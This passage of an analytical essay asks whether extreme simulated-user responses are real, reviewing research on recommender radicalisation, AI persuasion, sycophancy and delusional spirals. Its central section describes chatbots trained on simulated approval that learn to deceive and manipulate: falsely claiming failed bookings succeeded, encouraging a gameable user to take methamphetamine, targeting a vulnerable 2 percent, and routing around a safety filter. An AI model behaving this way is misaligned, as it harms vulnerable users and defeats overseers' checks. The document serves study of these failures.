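For *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and matched it with their survey answers. About 6 percent of them watched at least one video from an extremist channel, but 0.6 percent of participants, or about seven people, accounted for roughly four-fifths of the time spent on those channels.

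Prior resentment alone explains much of the viewing of these channels. The people who watched them had scored high on racial and gender resentment before Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded their viewing. Many had subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for them. The researchers found few signs of viewers who started with little resentment and followed one recommendation after another, though such viewers should make up a good part of the audience if the recommender were turning ordinary people into extremists.

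The evidence against a recommender effect is incomplete. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, and earlier recommendations may have made some of the resentful viewers resentful. Viewing records also can't show whether a resentful person became more resentful, and an average over 1,181 people can obscure changes in seven of them.

Homa Hosseinmardi, Amir Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) addressed the question of cause more directly in *Causally Estimating the Role of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*. Their bots, which were automated accounts, first copied a real user's viewing history. One bot then watched what the user had gone on to watch, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top suggestion. The difference between what the first bot and the others watched estimates how much of the user's later viewing came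 from the user's own choices.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, and the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while suggestions on the home page changed more slowly. These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing the typical partisan viewer toward more partisan content.

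However, a bot with a fixed rule has no beliefs to change, so the experiment measured what YouTube offered to someone with a given history, not how months of those offers affected the viewer. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated both the choice of content and how users' preferences change in response, and the experiment tests only the first. A policy trained to get clicks over a longer period might also choose quite different content. Both studies count against the claim that YouTube was radicalizing users in large numbers after 2019, but neither justifies treating a simulated user's response to a different policy as an artifact.

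### How far does one conversation with an AI move people?

Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring how preferences change, because researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation and ask about their beliefs afterward. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots based on 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group, an average chatbot moved them by 9.4 points. The most persuasive setup moved them by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who had disagreed at the start. Roughly 40 percent of the effect remained a month later.

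These effects are large for one short conversation, but far from a reversal. Someone who starts at 20 and moves by 26 points ends up at 46, still slightly on the side of disagreement. If 40 percent of that shift remains a month later, they are at about 30. The shift also concerns one policy question, whereas a full change of worldview involves dozens at once, and in Klausen's cases it also came with new friends and a new way of life.

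Individual beliefs can change faster. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and their evidence for it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they no longer leaned toward the theory. A plausibility filter that discarded every simulated user who abandoned a belief within a day would therefore exclude a change that real people make. However, these beliefs were specific factual claims that the chatbot could answer with facts, and loyalty to a political movement may be harder to change.

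Newer systems may be more persuasive still. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems beat champion debaters at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as how they answer a survey. But these are comparisons with human persuaders, and a small effect can still be small when tripled. Single conversations also can't show what weeks of daily contact might do, as in the cases of chatbot-related delusion.

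Measured shifts of this kind can help check a simulator's preference dynamics one step at a time. In the version of Rossi and colleagues' model without a lasting prejudice, each article has a weight of 0.1. A reader who starts at −0.5, clearly opposed, needs only eleven favorable articles to pass +0.5. The equation counts articles rather than days, so someone who reads ten a day would reverse their position in little more than a day. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first article moves this reader by 7.5 points, almost as much as an average chatbot achieved in a whole conversation. The shift fades only if the reader reads an opposing article, whereas more than half of the chatbots' effect was gone after a month. An engineer would have good reason to doubt this reader's response because each step is too large and lasts too long, whether or not any real person has ever changed sides that quickly.

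## Do real chatbot users respond as the simulated ones did?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots to change people's minds. A chatbot trained on its users' approval gets no such instruction, but it may learn to influence them anyway if that gets more approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that this happened with simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to gamble, steal or take drugs. An engineer might dismiss such ratings as a flaw in the simulator. Researchers have since published data on how real people respond to chatbots that agree with them too readily, which provides the closest available comparison between an extreme simulated response and real behavior.

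### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues built four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to give in to a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent urges | Encourage the behavior, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
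| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | A user asks about an issue in a way that reveals their politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to a batch of users, each with a different opening message written by a language model.
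2. A second language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful replies. At first it behaved well almost everywhere, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models changed in the same way, so the result isn't limited to one model. However, all of these models date from 2024 and the largest has only 27 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about how easily a current model's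 safety training would fail.

### When only 2 percent of users are gameable

In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth than have a chatbot approve of a habit they know is harmful. They therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. The two kinds of user gave different feedback, and the chatbot could read notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent.

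Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and behave appropriately with the rest. In one example, from a version trained with 10 percent gameable users, a fictional restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small amount would help him get through his shifts. The chatbot tells him to take the drug if the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but discourages him if they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress.

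A simplified calculation shows how 2 percent of users can have so much influence. In a batch of 160 conversations, they supply about three. If harmful replies earn all three the highest ratings, these conversations make up three of the ten that count as thumbs-up and serve as good examples. The chatbot's ratings from the other 157 users don't fall, provided it can tell the two groups apart.

On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same as before training. The test questions lacked the notes that triggered its harmful behavior.

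Labeling users as gullible might have made the task too easy, so the researchers also tried subtler cues. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit gameable users even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted extra caution. In another version, the researchers removed the notes and left only subtle differences in the users' opening messages. The chatbot had trouble telling the two kinds of user apart from one message but could do it with two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out who was gameable during the conversation and made many mistakes. In that version, 75 percent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20 percent of those with other users.

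In these checks, half of the users were gameable, not 2 percent. This matters when the chatbot can't reliably identify them. With the same error rates and 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable, the chatbot would give harmful replies to 15 gameable users and 196 others. Most of those replies would get poor ratings, so training would probably make the chatbot more cautious. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on the proportion of gameable users. The checks show that a chatbot can target gameable users without seeing the word "gullible", but they don't show that it can find a 2 percent minority without a clear sign.

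### How realistic is the simulated approval?

The gameable users approved of harmful replies because they were prompted to. In the overspending scenario, the model that rated the replies was told that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and that a non-gameable user wanted the opposite. Their approval is therefore an assumption about people, and the experiment shows what a chatbot learns if that assumption holds.

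Williams and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible for at least "certain minorities" of users. People may reward a chatbot for supporting their existing views. They may rate a reply before its harm becomes apparent, or be unable to see what the chatbot has done, as when a booking fails without their knowledge. A few may deliberately reward bad behavior. The chatbot targeted gameable users even when they were only 2 percent of the population, so the researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real people give such feedback.

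The researchers concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. In it, a simulated user who goes ahead with the harmful action always has a good experience, which can raise the ratings later in the conversation. A real person who tries online gambling for the first time may lose money that evening and blame the chatbot. The booking tool's constant failures are also artificial. The researchers say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would.

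The researchers did not test their chatbots on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. Instead they cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found similar effects with lower stakes. In that study, language models trained on evaluators' feedback learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

### Filtering out harmful conversations

A developer might try to remove the problem by discarding the worst conversations before each round of training. Williams and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the filter. They tried a simple harmful-or-harmless judgment, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale, discarding anything above 2. In a fourth version, they used the discarded conversations as bad examples.

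Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In booking-assistance, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed much of this even though it had access to the failed booking and was instructed to treat hidden errors as deception.

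This filter screened the chatbot's replies, while a plausibility filter screens the user's responses, but under either one the policy can still exploit whatever gets through. For example, if a filter discards any user who reverses a belief within a week, a recommender trained with it could learn to produce the reversal over two weeks.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did not help much either, even when they made up 75 percent of it, though it did make the chatbots look safer on the standard tests.

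### Harmful replies in real conversations

Real chatbots sometimes produce the kind of agreement that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer chatbot service of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to summarize the conversations and rate them for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values.

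About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, the chatbot agreed that glitches and coincidences proved a coordinated plot against the user, or that the user was a prophet or a divine being. The most common cause was the chatbot agreeing with something the user already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it.

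These are ratings of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who are harmed may not return to the chatbot and report it.

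Classification errors could instead inflate the figures. In a validation test, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe counted as close agreement. At a rate of 0.076 percent, if the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe ratings. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

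Evidence of approval comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, for all three kinds of potential. Real users, like the gameable users in the simulation, gave positive feedback to conversations that could harm them.

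Approval also depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief still received more thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, where users often expressed regret, received fewer. This fits Williams and colleagues' argument that people may reward a reply before its bad effects become clear.

The comparison has limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Most importantly, the flagged conversations include much milder cases than the simulated ones. In some, a chatbot regularly told someone what to do about a relationship, so the high ratings don't show that people approve of advice to take methamphetamine.

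### How many users are vulnerable?

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to someone's safety, in about one conversation in 300. That can't be compared directly with the simulated 2 percent, which is a proportion of people. Suppose 10,000 users have a million conversations between them, about 3,300 of which show severe vulnerability. Those could come from 3,300 people with one such conversation each, which is a third of all users, or from 33 people with a hundred each, which is a third of 1 percent.

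In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15 percent have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and gave the same figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, these proportions would amount to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

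All of these proportions are well below 2 percent, but a weekly figure misses people whose crisis falls in another week. Vulnerable people also aren't necessarily gameable. A person in crisis may want honest help and dislike flattery, while someone in good mental health may reward a chatbot for endorsing an expensive handbag. The figures show that many vulnerable people use chatbots, but the proportion of users who would reward harmful replies could be higher or lower than 2 percent. They also don't show that chatbots caused the crises, since some of these people would have been ill anyway.

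### Delusional spirals

The most extreme real conversations come from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of 19 such users, some through a support organization called the Human Line Project. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 message features, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient, and used a language model to find them. The model matched the majority judgment of human raters about 78 percent of the time.

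Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories with a chatbot, such as one about faster-than-light travel. Others believed that they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. Over 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, which includes merely summarizing what the user had said. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

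Moore and colleagues checked by hand and found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in just over half of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts: a third of 82 cases in one place and 17 percent in another. The lower figure may be a slip, because it is also the proportion of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence.

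These people were more extreme than the simulated users in how much they talked to chatbots. Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable. The 19 real users averaged over 20,000 messages each, counting the chatbots' replies. Their median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was 82, so a few conversations must have been very long. A simulated user who exchanged 20,000 messages with a chatbot about a new theory of physics would probably seem to be malfunctioning.

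Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and over 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. A policy rewarded for long conversations might therefore learn to do both. But these are correlations, and people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to discuss love and to keep talking.

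OpenAI objected that the study covered a small group of people selected because they had reported harm, according to Singh's *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting from March 2026. The company said the results did not reflect typical use or its newest models. It had supported the research by providing access to its tools but did not necessarily agree with the conclusions.

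The first objection is correct, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge it. They also excluded histories without signs of delusion, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how common delusions are among chatbot users. But selection doesn't weaken the evidence that such responses occur. The objection about newer models is harder to assess. GPT-4o, the model used in 81 percent of the chats, has been discontinued. The researchers found sycophancy and delusions in chats with its successor, GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two models.

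### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, which was close to the risk shown in the simulation. Besides flattering users, the chatbot validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favor more agreeable replies. Its offline tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the chatbot's behavior was slightly off,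 but OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release.

This is the best real-world evidence that training on users' approval can make a chatbot more harmful, because OpenAI changed the training and then saw the chatbot's behavior change. But it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the chatbot used memory and recent data, and its account did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

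The update also affected a larger share of users than the simulation did. GPT-4o became more agreeable with users in general, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because so many of them noticed. Williams and colleagues' chatbot behaved well with 98 percent of its users. A real chatbot that did the same would be much harder to catch, since most users would have nothing to complain about.

### Has training on real feedback produced targeting?

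Records from real users support the simulations' assumptions that vulnerable people use chatbots and that people sometimes approve of replies that could harm them. But the records don't show that training on real feedback has taught a chatbot to find a 2 percent minority and treat it differently.

Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations with more vulnerable users, which is the closest sign of targeting. The pattern was similar for users who were attached to the chatbot, depended on it or treated it as an authority. But a chatbot that treated everyone alike could produce the same pattern if vulnerable people asked for confirmation more often. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also varied by topic, from about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle to under 1 percent for software development.

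Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary training does not strongly reward such replies. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores as the reward for the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model choose the best. When the model had more replies to choose from, the share of its choices that were disempowering did not change much. However, Anthropic had trained that preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the result is weak evidence about training on thumbs-up alone.

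Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, especially from about June, shortly after Anthropic released its Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 models. The increase was gradual, though, which suggests that the releases were not the only cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in chatbots, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. As chatbots improved, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about simple mistakes, which would make worrying conversations a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not attribute the increase to any single cause.

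Williams and colleagues noticed that some of the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companies known to train on user feedback or engagement. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but a handful of publicized cases can't show whether the cause was the training or the people those companies attracted. In the simulation, the researchers could change the notes about a fictional user, keep everything else the same, and see whether the chatbot's advice changed. A company could do the same with the stored memories of test accounts, both before and after training its chatbot on real feedback.

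## What would show that an extreme simulated response is genuine?

At least one real person has spent 16 hours in a day on Instagram, and a few have exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. These cases don't tell an engineer whether the policy that kept a simulated user watching videos for 14 hours a day would do the same to anyone real. That conclusion rests on three claims:

1. Existence: some real people reach a similar state.
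2. Cause: content like the policy's can bring them to it, about as quickly as in the simulation.
3. Targeting: the policy could find those people and reach them, using only the information it would have after release.

The documented cases are direct evidence that extreme responses occur, but only partial evidence that ranking policies cause them. K.G.M.'s trial did not isolate the effect of the ranking policy, and many viewers of extremist YouTube channels had sought those channels out.

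Evidence for targeting is weaker still, since Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned it only with simulated users. But a policy can reach susceptible users without recognizing them if it shows everyone the same content. It needs to recognize them when the content would drive most users away, because it then gains only if it limits that content to the few who respond.

### Why an optimizer finds the simulator's errors

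An extreme response deserves some suspicion even before we compare it with evidence about people. Training favors whatever earns the most reward, and an error in the simulator can raise reward as easily as a human weakness can. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option's true value will on average be lower than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

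Their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. By the same calculation, the highest estimate averages about 2.5 with a hundred options and 3.2 with a thousand. Training may involve trying far more policies than that, but many of them resemble one another and share the same errors, so the highest estimate grows more slowly.

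The curse causes less disappointment when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper replaced some wrong numbers but kept this finding. If a few policies really do keep viewers watching much longer than the rest, the winner is more likely to be one of them.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and to move it further when the errors are large. Suppose that policies for the video feed produce an average of one hour of viewing a day, that their true effects vary with a standard deviation of one hour, and that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of three hours. If the effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a policy with 14 simulated hours is 1 + 13 × 1²/(1² + 3²), or 2.3 hours. If the errors had a standard deviation of only one hour, the best estimate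 would be 7.5 hours.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption of bell curves, which may be wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a reward that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and ask how good options are when their reward exceeds a very high threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, and the true value has a much lighter tail, the selected options are no better than average. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the selected options get better without limit as the threshold rises.

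For simulated users, the true value is the human response and the error is the simulator's mistake. A response of fourteen hours could then reflect a great deal about people or almost nothing, depending on which of the two has the heavier tail. If both are heavy-tailed, a very large total usually comes from one extreme part rather than two moderately large ones, so the response would probably be either mostly real or mostly error.

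These theorems are only a rough guide. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice, and a simulator is likely to make its largest errors about unusual people, for whom it has the least data. Viewing also cannot exceed 24 hours a day. The curse justifies starting with a low probability that the response is genuine, but not a probability of zero.

### Hasn't someone, somewhere, done everything?

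Finding one real person who did something similar isn't enough to show that an extreme simulated response is genuine, because such a person can nearly always be found. Billions of people use the internet, so somebody has watched videos for 14 hours, changed religion in a month or fallen in love with a chatbot. If one example were enough, engineers could hardly ever discard a response, even when a simulated user watched videos for 14 hours only because its tiredness setting was broken.

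This objection defeats any argument that a simulated response is genuine just because some human has behaved that way. Finding a human example rules out only the possibility that the behavior is physically or mentally impossible, like watching for 26 hours in a day or reading a hundred long articles in a minute. An artifact can easily produce a number that some human has also produced. For instance, someone watching videos for 14 hours while sick in bed is no evidence that the policy's choice of videos can keep anyone watching.

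The claims about cause and targeting are much harder to establish than the claim about existence, because they concern this policy and not human behavior in general. A response can meet the existence claim and still fail either of the others. Failing to find a similar person also doesn't prove that the response is an artifact, because perhaps nobody has encountered such a policy yet.

### How much should each finding change the estimate?

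We can use Bayes' rule to weigh each finding by how much more probable it would be if the response were genuine than if it were an artifact. A response is genuine here if the policy would push at least a few real people into far heavier viewing, even if they stopped short of 14 hours.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the engineers start at a 20 percent chance that the response is genuine, and then learn of the 16-hour day. They would have a 0.95 probability of finding such a case if the response were genuine, and 0.90 if it were an artifact. The two are close because K.G.M. never encountered this policy, and her day would have happened whether or not the simulator models tiredness correctly. The new estimate is

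(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91, or about 21 percent.

Now suppose instead that they run the policy in a second simulator, which another team built independently, and the exploit still works. The probability of this is 0.7 if the response is genuine but only 0.2 if it is an artifact, because the second simulator is unlikely to contain the same error. The estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30, or about 47 percent.

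| Finding | Probability if genuine | Probability if artifact | Estimate after starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-hour day once occurred | 0.95 | 0.90 | 21% |
| The exploit works in an independent simulator | 0.7 | 0.2 | 47% |
| The exploit fails in an independent simulator | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9% |
| The exploit works in a simulator with the same flaws | 0.7 | 0.65 | 21% |

A vivid case can therefore be much weaker evidence than a dull technical check. Repeating the test in a near copy of the first simulator also adds almost no evidence, as the last row shows.

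The starting figure of 20 percent could come from the three claims. If existence has a probability of 0.99, cause 0.4 given existence, and targeting 0.5 given both, the chance that all three hold is about 20 percent. Making existence certain would barely change that figure, but making cause certain would raise it to about 50 percent. The most useful tests therefore address the claim in greatest doubt. What developers should do at 21 or 47 percent depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is a question about the plausibility threshold.

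### Searching logs and case files

An engineer can use logs to test whether real users behave this way, provided the search matches the simulated behavior. For the invented feed, the engineer should look for people whose viewing rose steeply over ten days, not just for people with one very long day. If there are a few, the engineer can also check whether what they watched during the rise resembled the policy's choices.

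Failing to find a behavior is stronger evidence that it is rare when the search covers more users. If none of N randomly chosen users shows the behavior, the proportion who would show it is below 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. If none of the 107 people who donated their TikTok histories to Yang and colleagues showed a steep rise, the rate could still be nearly 3 percent. If none of 10,000 people did, the upper limit would fall to 0.03 percent. Both limits apply only to the feeds those people used.

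Case files, such as court records and chat histories, are better for behavior that is too rare or too private for ordinary logs. They often record the order of events, which can rule out an explanation. For example, if a person's beliefs changed before they began using a recommender, the recommender didn't start the change. But as with K.G.M.'s lawsuit, such files can't be used to estimate how common the behavior is.

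### Changing one assumption at a time

A test of cause can begin inside the simulator. The engineers change one assumption, leave everything else alone and see whether the exploit still works. For the 14-hour user, the results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Change | Viewing on day ten | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 h | |
| Tiredness grows with each hour watched | 6 h | The simulator exaggerates, but the exploit survives |
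| The viewing habit fades after a day off | 13 h | The exploit doesn't depend on an unbreakable habit |
| Same videos in random order | 2 h | The policy's ordering produces most of the increase |

If adding tiredness had brought viewing back to one hour, the exploit would have depended entirely on a user who never tires. Running the old policy tests only the exploit the engineers have already found, so they can also retrain the policy against the corrected user to see whether another exploit takes its place.

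*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) shows that a simulation's results can depend on how users are assumed to choose. It simulates 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, with a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. When users pick at random from the suggestions, those who start with a far-right item see the far-right share of their suggestions grow from roughly 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users are more likely to pick items they value, they consume less extreme content on average than they would have without the recommender.

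An audit in which simulated users follow recommendations blindly would therefore find a danger that largely disappears when users choose according to their preferences. Preferences may not explain the whole difference, because the second simulation also gives each user a first item from their favorite topic. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present the model as a possible explanation, not a realistic account of YouTube. The model also keeps preferences fixed, so it can't show what would happen if recommendations changed them.

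An exploit can depend on an assumption and still be genuine. Kasirzadeh and Evans's tampering policy, for example, depends on a polarization rule that has some support from field research. The test replaces the vague question of whether the response looks human with the specific and often measurable question of whether the assumption holds for some people. It can miss a problem when two flaws each produce the response independently, because correcting only one leaves the response unchanged.

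### Repeating the exploit in another simulator

Roboticists have long worried about behavior that works in only one simulator. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) uses two simulators to develop movements for a humanoid robot. Language models that play users also need to be checked against a second simulator.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two versions of a customer-service agent on users played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. For one version, the model's temperature was set low, which made the users' replies more predictable, and for the other it was set high, which made them more varied. The agent trained on predictable users earned more reward and kept its high scores in tests with DeepSeek users. But when GPT-4.1 played the users, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, and the agent trained on varied users eventually overtook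 it.

The researchers conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit patterns in DeepSeek's responses, for example by using phrases that drew out extra hints. A trick that works on DeepSeek but not on GPT-4.1 is unlikely to reflect a human weakness, even if GPT-4.1 is no more humanlike than DeepSeek.

Changing the language model may not be enough to make a simulator independent, because different models share many faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators built on language models with 451 people who played customers in 165 service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too uniform in style and too positive in their feedback. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. An exploit that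 depends on excessive cooperation could therefore work in all 31 simulators but not on any real customer.

Policies can also exploit simulated users' tendency to agree with a chatbot's errors, according to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026). A stronger test would pair a language model with a different kind of simulator, such as equations fitted to another company's logs.

A failure to replicate can also mislead. *MIMESIS* (2026) includes a recorded conversation in which a real user accepted an assistant's inconsistent explanation. Users simulated by leading language models noticed the inconsistencies and objected. An exploit that relies on credulity might therefore work on people but fail on these simulated users. This is one reason for giving a genuine exploit a 0.3 probability of failing in the second simulator.

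The second simulator must also respond sensibly to an untried policy. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users of coding agents from recorded sessions and tests them both on the recorded replies and with a more proactive agent. A rival simulator, which had the user's actual later messages in its prompt, scored nearly as well at reproducing single replies (51.3 against 53.2 out of 100), but the proactive agent won less often with it. A simulator's accuracy on recorded replies is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to something new.

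Finally, the engineers need to keep a fixed copy of each model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated a test of ChatGPT-5 about two months after the original and found the balance of good and bad behavior reversed, while GPT-4o gave roughly the same results. If a company changes a hosted model between two runs, an exploit can appear or vanish for reasons unrelated to users.

### Natural experiments and tests on live platforms

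Cause is hard to establish from real records because people might have done the same thing without the policy. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Some of these customers would have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks overstates the recommender's effect. Likewise, someone who watches a feed for six hours might otherwise have spent the evening on another feed.

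A natural experiment can supply the missing comparison. In one, an event changes what some people see for reasons unrelated to their susceptibility, such as an app update that reaches half of all phones a week early. OpenAI's sycophantic update also changed the chatbot suddenly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company could compare the same users before, during and after the update and look for the few whose use or beliefs changed sharply.

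Large platforms can also run their own experiments. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyzes a Netflix experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept an older version of the recommender while the other received continual updates. If one person in a thousand were susceptible to something in the updates, a sample this large would include about 8,600 of them.

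Comparing average viewing times would still miss users with extreme responses. If one user in a thousand watched for five extra hours a day, the average would rise by only 18 seconds a day. To find these users, engineers would have to compare the heaviest viewers in the two groups, or count how many people in each group had a steep rise in viewing. The Netflix comparison also covered every change to its personalization during those weeks, so it couldn't isolate the effect of one exploit. An experiment that changed only one policy could isolate that effect.

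### Could the policy find susceptible people?

A simulated user may reveal its weakness in ways that no real person would, as the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' study did through the notes about them. Researchers can test for targeting by removing every cue that the deployed system wouldn't have and training again.

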